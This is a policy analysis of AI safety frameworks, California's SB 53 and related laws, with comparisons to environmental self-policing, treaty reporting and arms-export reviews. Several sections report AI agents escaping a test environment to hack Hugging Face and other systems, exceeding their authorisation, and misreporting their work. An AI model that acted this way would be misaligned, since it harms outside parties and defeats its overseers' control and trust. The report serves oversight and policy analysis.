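Some revisions make a framework stricter. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a new version that would include the safeguards it had added that summer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). But frequent changes make it harder to hold a company to its commitments. Anthropic, for example, released version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0.

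### Why did OpenAI hold back?

OpenAI's decision to slow Astra may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Its safety framework may have prompted the decision, but the company may also have been protecting its business or responding to politicians.

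Some of the slowdown had little to do with the framework. After OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its systems. Almost any company would have done something similar after an embarrassing attack. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated Sol only High, so the framework's strictest rules did not cover it.

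OpenAI took other measures directly because of Astra's rating. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that it monitors training and tests involving tools for every model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, it extended monitoring to all other uses of tools for Astra alone. It also stopped Astra work that did not meet the new security standard, and by 18 August it had not resumed a significant number of these tasks.

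This difference in treatment is the best evidence that a framework has constrained an AI developer. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold before it built Astra, the framework called for safeguards during development, and the company then treated Astra more strictly than models below the threshold. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says the wider security changes caused "great cost and delays". However, this evidence comes from OpenAI's own posts, and the company might have restricted such a capable hacking model without a written rule.

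Public pressure was also growing. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed security incidents of their own, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). TechSpot notes that OpenAI announced its broader slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. But OpenAI had already restricted work on Astra by 7 August, before the 18 August announcement, so Sanders's threat probably came too late to cause the first restrictions, though it may have affected how the company presented the later ones.

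The commercial explanation is that customers won't buy AI agents they can't rely on. Albergotti (2026) writes in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, "Safety is the product." This is a good explanation for keeping agents from breaking into other companies' systems, but a weaker one for limiting who can use Astra's hacking abilities, since many security firms would pay for them. However, a major attack that used Astra could have cost OpenAI far more than those sales were worth.

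Some people suspect a different commercial motive. Later in August, OpenAI asked California to require more monitoring during development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said such rules would burden smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That motive could explain why OpenAI wants rules for everyone, but not why it slowed its own work two weeks earlier.

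Anthropic also held back a model in 2026. Its Mythos system found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in almost every major browser and operating system, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The company did not release a model of this kind to the public until June, when it launched Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. The department used an export-control power, so it may have been more worried about foreign users than about the quality of the safeguards. Either way, Anthropic's judgement that the model was ready for release was not final.

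Commercial caution explains more of OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), Saachi Jain said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. OpenAI had planned to put the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, where customers would soon have noticed these faults. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and still had that new and very capable model to sell, so the delay cost it less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to offer.

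The framework may still have played a part. It has no separate threshold for honesty or obeying instructions, but once a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself taking harmful actions without permission. GPT-6.1 was an update to a model at that level. In the reported remarks, Jain mentioned a "bar" that the model failed to meet but did not say whether it came from the framework. The Safety Advisory Group's written recommendation, if there was one, could show which rule the group applied and whether it set the bar before seeing the results.

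## What changes when the law makes AI developers follow their own frameworks?

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but it lets them decide how strict those frameworks are. The maximum fine is trivial for a leading developer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, but based the case on much older laws.

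### What SB 53 requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts to suggest an alternative. The group proposed a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put it into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch" in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

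*California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These thresholds are harder to dispute than Australia's test of a "significant" impact, which landholders applied to their own land clearing.

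A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of model weights, use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. It must then comply with that framework. The company can change the framework without anyone's approval, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

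The framework must address catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

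When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. For models it uses internally, it must send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

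Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. These measures could help with the problem at Boeing, where employees who knew about the slow simulator response apparently never told the FAA, but SB 53 does not require employees to report what they know.

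A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the publication, honesty, reporting or compliance rules. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. Smaller developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but they aren't named in the penalty clause.

### How do other laws compare?

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
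| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

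The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's SB 53 by banning the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could have followed its own weak framework and still violated that ban, because the company did not write the standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the final law's disclosure duties, including its 72-hour deadline.

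The EU sets its own standard, though a loose one. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, define in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They still choose many of the tests and thresholds. But the European Commission can evaluate a model and restrict its sale, and California can do neither under SB 53.

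The United States has no comparable federal law. OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill that is before Congress but has not passed, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). Under SB 53, California's emergency office can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also violates SB 53. Federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California even if Congress attached no penalty to it.

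### Eight minutes of sales

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The quarter had 132,480 minutes, so the time Anthropic needed to take in $1 million was

*$1 million ÷ ($17 billion ÷ 132,480 minutes) ≈ 7.8 minutes*

Breaking the framework can easily be worth more than the maximum fine. Suppose following it would delay a model by one day and cost Anthropic 1% of that day's sales. The company would lose about $1.8 million in revenue, so the maximum fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, but a delay of a few weeks would make the gap between the loss and the fine far larger.

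The state could fine a company for several violations, and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. Even 80 maximum fines would total $80 million, less than half a day of Anthropic's sales.

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its level in the third quarter of 2026 for a full year, it would total $68 billion. The EU's 3% cap would then be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The cap on a fine imposed in 2026 would be much lower, because the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and a full year at that rate would put the cap at $168 million.

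A company might still fear a small fine if it came with a public finding that it had broken a safety promise. Customers could leave, and investors could doubt the company's other claims. The resulting losses would add to F, the penalty in the earlier inequality. But they depend on a finding of a violation, which is hard to get when the promise is vague.

### An ambiguous rule

The law's first public test came about five weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that also criticised xAI and Google, alleged that the framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

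*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking SB 53 and called its framework's wording ambiguous. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were meant for models that combined High cybersecurity skills with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

OpenAI may have intended the narrower reading. But it wrote the rule, and it offered that reading when it was releasing a model that the broader reading would have delayed. Before 2026, this would have been an argument about the company's good faith. Under SB 53, a court could decide what the framework means, but only the attorney general, not the Midas Project, can bring the case.

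The attorney general would then have to show that OpenAI broke a rule that OpenAI itself calls unclear. If OpenAI had also publicly claimed to comply, it could defend that claim as reasonable and made in good faith. Companies therefore have a legal reason to write vague rules, in addition to the commercial ones.

Judges could remove that advantage by reading unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with insurance policies. SB 53 gives them some support, because courts must interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A single ruling of that kind might lead developers to write much clearer frameworks, but it might also lead them to promise less.

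### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when the models' agents escaped the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to San Jose Inside's *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

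*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Yet the attack looks like the kind of event an AI safety law should bring to a government's attention. The table compares the attack with each of the four parts of the definition of a critical safety incident.

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face attack |
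|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Nothing reported near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

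Only the last part covers a warning sign that has not yet hurt anyone. It might have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape, but software can escape through a security hole without deceiving anybody. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether the risk has materially increased, so the trigger for reporting is partly self-administered, as it is for many of the reviews that companies and ministries conduct.

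Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The earlier bill would have required more of developers, but it is hard to know whether it would have prevented this attack. A company that believed its test environment was secure might have certified it as secure under either bill.

The EU might not have learned about the attack through its incident rules either. Its code of practice asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the AI Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents were running on experimental models. Lawyers could argue over whether an attack on an outside company still counts as testing.

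OpenAI's framework had a similar gap, since its rules on safeguards during development did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. A legal duty to follow a framework adds no requirements in areas the framework doesn't cover, so OpenAI could have followed every one of those rules and still lost control of its agents.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, about unpublished risk assessments. Leaving an assessment unpublished could violate SB 53 if it concerned a publicly released model, because the developer must publish a summary by the release date. It would be lawful if the assessment concerned only internal use, because the developer sends that summary to the state confidentially. A company may also redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

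### California goes to court

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office then demanded documents from OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco.

In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

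Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, this number came from an investigation with subpoenas, not from the reports that SB 53 requires.

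The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without details, because some incidents may have been as serious as the Hugging Face attack and others may have been brief lapses that harmed nobody. Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide full information and answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, the company is at least partly responsible for the uncertainty.

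OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The company also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

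No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint gives only the state's side, and Bonta makes his claims "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a plaintiff has yet to prove. OpenAI announced the escape and the attack, so neither is in dispute. The main disagreements are about what the company knew beforehand, whether its public statements were misleading and whether it has obstructed the investigation.

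### Does the lawsuit use SB 53?

SB 53 does not appear to be one of the legal grounds for the case. Neither the complaint's caption nor Bonta's introduction cites it. The caption cites California's unfair competition law and a provision on public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with the rights of a whole community. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists the alleged violations as deceptive acts, unfair acts and creating a public nuisance.

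Some of the allegations describe conduct that SB 53 prohibits. Bonta claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. If those policies were part of its published framework, both claims might have fallen under the new law.

The older laws probably let the state seek more. SB 53 provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he considers illegal, and the unfair competition law allows such orders. It also allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, and the total could be very large for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

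They also cover more kinds of harm, since a public nuisance doesn't have to threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in property. The state also doesn't need to argue about what an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework meant, because it can ask whether the tests were unreasonably dangerous. But these laws were not written for AI, and a judge may not accept that a testing programme is a public nuisance.

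SB 53 may still have helped indirectly. When a company must publish how it handles catastrophic risk, the state can compare those detailed statements with the company's conduct. But OpenAI published a framework before the law required one, so Bonta could probably have brought much the same case without SB 53.

### Does legal force weaken the promise?

Once a company can be fined for breaking a promise, its lawyers have a reason to remove any promise it might break. Similarly, Downs and colleagues' argument about treaties suggests that governments expecting enforcement may agree only to rules they would have followed anyway.

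In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers its legal duties. The framework describes how the company tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, how it protects model weights, and how it responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could differ from the legal requirements or go beyond them.

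There is a good case for this arrangement. A company can use a voluntary policy to try out ambitious ideas that it might not publish if each one could lead to a lawsuit. Regulators also get a document organised around the subjects the law lists.

But the arrangement may also let Anthropic break its best-known safety promises without breaking SB 53. Anthropic could argue that the law requires it to follow only the compliance framework. A court might disagree, since SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policy could fit that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. Lying about the voluntary policy could be illegal either way, because the ban on false statements covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

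In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. The timing is consistent with the idea that developers promise less when their promises become legally enforceable, but the company blamed competition, and the promise was not in a document that it treated as binding. Other leading developers had weakened similar pledges, so the change is hard to attribute to the law.

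Stelling and colleagues graded developers' frameworks in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. A better test would be to grade the new versions in the same way and compare companies that the law covers with those too small for it. If the covered companies' scores fell, or if they changed "will" to "may" more often, that would be good evidence of thinning. If their scores rose, the law may have made lawyers and managers take the documents more seriously.

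### Should the law fix what a framework says?

SB 53 specifies which subjects a large developer's framework must cover but not what the developer must promise. For instance, the developer must describe how it approaches outside assessment, but the law doesn't set a minimum amount of it. A company with modest thresholds and many escape clauses can comply more easily than one with strict rules.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the flexible approach. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design and disclose their own practices, and governments check the claims and learn what to require later.

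One writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the California emergency office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, so all three have an interest in the outcome. Their argument is still strong, and recent events support it. If legislators had written a threshold based on ExploitBench into law in 2025, it would not now distinguish GPT-6 Astra, which got a perfect score, from a model that is even better at hacking.

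The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics thought even the law's limited requirements could burden developers and slow innovation. That concern is stronger for a small company than for one that sells $1 million worth of services every eight minutes, and the law doesn't cover the smallest developers.

A more basic weakness of the flexible approach is that SB 53 collects too little of the evidence it is supposed to produce. Most of its definition of an incident requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so the state may not hear about the near misses it would learn the most from. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of its definitions of which models and developers it covers, but not of which incidents they must report.

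SB 53 also does not give officials a right to enter a laboratory or run their own tests. Checks inside a company may be especially important during development, when safeguards can be weaker than in released products. Groups such as METR testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to control the models' behavior, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

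Legislators could require each framework to state, at a minimum, how much risk the company accepts, which result triggers which safeguard, who decides and how long the company has to act. The company would still choose the tests and could replace them as they went out of date. The law could also let changes to a threshold take effect only after publication, so that managers couldn't relax a threshold on the day a model failed it.

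Companies would not have to invent much to meet these requirements. Stelling and colleagues found that developers could greatly improve their frameworks just by adopting practices that some of them already used. Requiring minimum content would also make violations easier to identify, as the xAI dispute showed. xAI had named a test and a number, so outsiders could object that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed.

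A numerical limit can still be far too generous, as xAI's was, and still satisfy a law that requires only a number. To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Governments already make that decision for most products that pose a risk to strangers, but California has so far left it to the companies.

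## Can a self-review bind without outside verification?

SB 53 gives California no inspectors who can enter an AI laboratory, so the state has to rely on other pressures to make developers review themselves honestly. The evidence that such pressures work is strongest where outsiders keep watching or asking questions. American factories were more likely to keep promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely. Human rights reporting seems to help when experts and local critics can challenge a government's account. Courts have made governments carry out reviews they had skipped, but have rarely determined the final result. When employers in New York City could decide whether a law applied to them, few published the audit it required.

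### When do factories keep a promise to police themselves?

Since the mid-1990s, the EPA has let companies avoid most of the fine for a violation if they find it themselves, report it promptly, fix it and take steps to prevent another. Companies that accept this deal also commit to keep looking for problems. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies followed through on such commitments.

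Using data from 1993 to 2003, one study compared industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act that had committed to regulate themselves under different kinds of government pressure. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

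Surveillance helped while threats did not, and Short and Toffel explain the difference through managers' motives. A manager who volunteers may feel responsible for the promise, while one who gives in to a threat may do only enough to make the threat go away. A simpler explanation is that threats bring in reluctant companies, which would have done badly anyway. The two explanations are hard to separate because the threats were not assigned at random. Either way, a regulator should expect less from a promise it obtained by threat.

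The result on surveillance is more convincing because inspectors usually find more violations where they look more often, which would tend to make closely watched facilities look worse.

But an inspection is a form of external verification, even if the inspector never reads the company's internal audit. The study therefore shows only that self-policing can add to inspection. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

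Regulators can undermine this arrangement by rewarding self-reporting with less scrutiny. In a related paper from 2011, Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that reported their own violations. Those facilities did improve, so the lighter treatment seemed justified at the time. But if surveillance helps keep companies honest, a regulator that keeps withdrawing it may eventually lose the benefit. California would have a different problem with AI developers because it has never routinely inspected them.

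### Does it help to report in public?

Governments that join the main United Nations human rights treaties must report regularly on their own conduct. Under the convention against torture, a government reports within a year of joining and then every four years. Ten independent experts read the report, question the government's delegation in public and publish recommendations. They cannot fine the government, and they cannot enter its prisons without its consent.

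When the convention on racial discrimination was negotiated in 1965, several governments, including those of Sweden, the Netherlands and France, thought self-reports would be meaningless unless individuals could also file complaints (Creamer and Simmons 2019, *The Proof Is in the Process*).

Later research is more favourable to reporting. Creamer and Simmons describe four ways it could improve a government's conduct:

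- Officials who write and defend the reports may come to accept the treaty's standards.
- Ministries may learn what is happening in their own prisons or courts, and get better at dealing with it.
- Campaigners, journalists and legislators may use the review to put pressure on the government.
- The experts' recommendations may gradually make a vague treaty more precise.

The third of these does not depend on the government's goodwill. Local groups can send the experts a "shadow report" that contradicts the official one. Newspapers may then cover the hearing, and opposition politicians can quote the recommendations in parliament. Four years later, the experts can ask what the government did about those recommendations. A government may ignore one embarrassing session, but it is harder to give the same excuse at every review.

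Selection is a problem here too, since governments that respect human rights may be more willing to report on them. Simmons and Creamer (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter*, collected data on states' reports under the torture convention and concluded that the process made torture less widespread. They also looked for evidence of the steps between reporting and the decline in torture, such as shadow reports, press coverage and legislative activity on torture. *The Proof Is in the Process* extends that search to other treaties, countries and years.

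This is a sensible way to deal with selection, because if reporting were only a sign of a good government, journalists and campaigners would have no special reason to become more active around a review. But it does not fully solve the problem, since a new government that wants reform might file its overdue reports, give campaigners more freedom and train its police all at once.

Other scholars, including Oona Hathaway and Emilie Hafner-Burton, have argued that human rights treaties achieve little because enforcement is weak. Lupu's finding that joining the torture convention had no significant effect on torture seems to support them. But a government can join and then never send a report, so repeated questioning may do some good even if joining does little by itself.

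Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention lack most of what makes human rights reporting work. No committee questions governments about them, and governments can keep them secret. The Soviet Union also had no free press or independent campaigners to contradict its declarations. Reporting is therefore likely to be least effective in countries that have the most to hide.

AI developers fall somewhere in between. Groups such as the Midas Project can read a company's published safety framework and accuse the company of breaking it, much as a local group writes a shadow report. But nobody holds regular hearings where the company has to answer, and the summaries developers send to California about their internal models are confidential.

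### What can a judge review?

Before a British company can export weapons, the government must assess how the buyer may use them. It should refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use them in a serious violation of the laws of war. The government may also want the sale to go ahead, for the sake of the arms industry or its relations with the buyer.

A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Houthi rebels in Yemen in March 2015, and Britain continued to license arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT), a British pressure group, went to court to stop the exports. *Campaign Against Arms Trade, R (On the Application Of)* (2019), the Court of Appeal's judgment on CAAT's appeal, describes in unusual detail how a government reviewed itself.

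The Ministry of Defence kept a database of alleged unlawful strikes, known as the Tracker. The ministry later removed the database's column headed "International Humanitarian Law Breach". Officials studied the incidents and raised many with the Saudis, but did not try to decide whether any particular strike had broken the law. They relied on Saudi assurances, British training and close contacts between the two armed forces. Ministers described the decision to keep selling arms as "finely balanced".

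CAAT argued that ministers could not know whether assurances and training reduced the risk without judging the earlier strikes. In October 2016, for example, the coalition bombed a funeral in the capital, Sana'a, killing 132 people by the UN's count. The government replied that exporting states are not courts, and that it would often lack the information to judge another country's airstrike.

The judges agreed with CAAT on this point. They accepted that some incidents would remain unclear, but thought the government could have reached a view on many of them and that "at least the attempt had to be made" (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, 2019).

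The judges examined the review despite the secrecy. They read classified evidence, and security-cleared lawyers called special advocates argued CAAT's case in closed hearings. But the judges could intervene only if no reasonable minister could have adopted the government's process, and they could not replace the government's view of the risk with their own.

The ruling therefore required a better review but allowed the same answer. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Campaign Against the Arms Trade)* (2019), existing licences did not have to stop immediately, and CAAT had not asked for that. The government promised not to grant new licences for arms that might be used in Yemen while it reconsidered. In July 2020 it decided that any violations had been isolated incidents and started granting licences again. CAAT's *Claimants Amended Statement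 of Facts and Grounds* (2020) accused the government of missing serious cases and wrongly denying that they formed a pattern, but the High Court rejected this second challenge in 2023.

CAAT's first case achieved substantive constraint by holding up new licences for about a year. It is much less clear that the case reduced harm in Yemen, because companies could keep delivering under licences they already held.

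### The F-35 cases

In the next dispute, the British government made the adverse finding itself. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to export of military parts that might be used by Israel* (2025) explains that in September 2024 ministers decided Israel was not committed to following the laws of war in Gaza, concluded there was a clear risk of serious violations, and suspended about 30 export licences. But they exempted parts that British companies supply to the international F-35 fighter programme, some of which end up in Israeli aircraft.

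The government said that withholding these parts from Israel would disrupt the whole programme, which would harm national security and Britain's standing in NATO. The Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq challenged the exemption. In June 2025 the High Court called the matter an "acutely sensitive and political issue" that was for the government to decide, according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*. The Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal that November in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025).

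GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, a statement by a legal group that supported the case, points out that the judges never found that the exemption complied with the laws of war, because they decided that the question was not for them. The exports could continue without any court having ruled on whether international law allowed them.

Al-Haq says its lawsuit helped bring about the suspension of the other licences, according to the Gulf Daily News article *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*. That is plausible, since the case was already under way when ministers suspended them. But Britain had also elected a new government two months earlier, and Al-Haq has an interest in claiming credit.

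A Dutch appeal court in The Hague went further in February 2024. It assessed the risk itself, found it clear and ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the appeal court should have left that assessment to the government. But it also found that the minister had not applied the licensing test properly, and gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence. The ban remained in force in the meantime.

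| Case | What the judges examined | What they left to the government | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, English Court of Appeal, 2019 | Whether ministers had tried to assess past strikes | How great the future risk was | The government had to decide again |
| F-35 parts, English courts, 2025 | Whether ministers had acted lawfully under domestic law | Whether the programme justified the risk | Exports continued |
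| F-35 parts, Hague appeal court, 2024 | The risk itself | Very little | Direct exports to Israel stopped |
| F-35 parts, Dutch Supreme Court, 2025 | Whether the minister had applied the right test | The risk itself | The government had to decide again, with the ban still in force |

The two Dutch rulings show why it matters whether exports continue while the government reconsiders. In Britain in 2019, existing exports continued during the new review, so ministers lost little by taking their time, whereas in the Netherlands exports stopped. As with American environmental lawsuits, a court can use delay to put pressure on a reviewing party even if it cannot choose the outcome. But the Dutch ban covered only direct exports to Israel. In July 2024 a court in The Hague refused to extend it to parts that went to other countries first, so the ban may have rerouted some parts more than it reduced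 the total supply.

### What if the reviewing party decides whether it needs a review?

New York City's Local Law 144 seems stricter than most of these arrangements because it requires an outside auditor. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates ten business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

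The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

The employer first decides whether the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies. Its rules cover software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Software that produces a score counts if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore claim that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters treat the score as just one factor among several, and a rejected applicant has no way to check whether they do.

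For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, others may have used it in ways the law doesn't cover, and a few may have hidden their audits deep in their websites. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. The same uncertainty makes it hard for the city to enforce the law.

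Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require them to act if an audit finds a disparity. But rejected applicants could use a published ratio of 0.75 as evidence in a discrimination case. An employer that doubts its software has more to lose from publishing an audit than one that trusts it.

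According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also leave the auditors free to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore both follow the rules and learn quite different amounts about the same product.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while DiNapoli's staff rechecked the same companies and found 17. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency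 had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

The main weakness here is the low chance of being caught, not the size of the fine. The first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a year of it could cost about $546,000. But if all 17 possible violations were real and the agency would catch one in 17 elsewhere, the expected fine would be about $32,000. The true figure is probably lower, since the agency never examines most employers.

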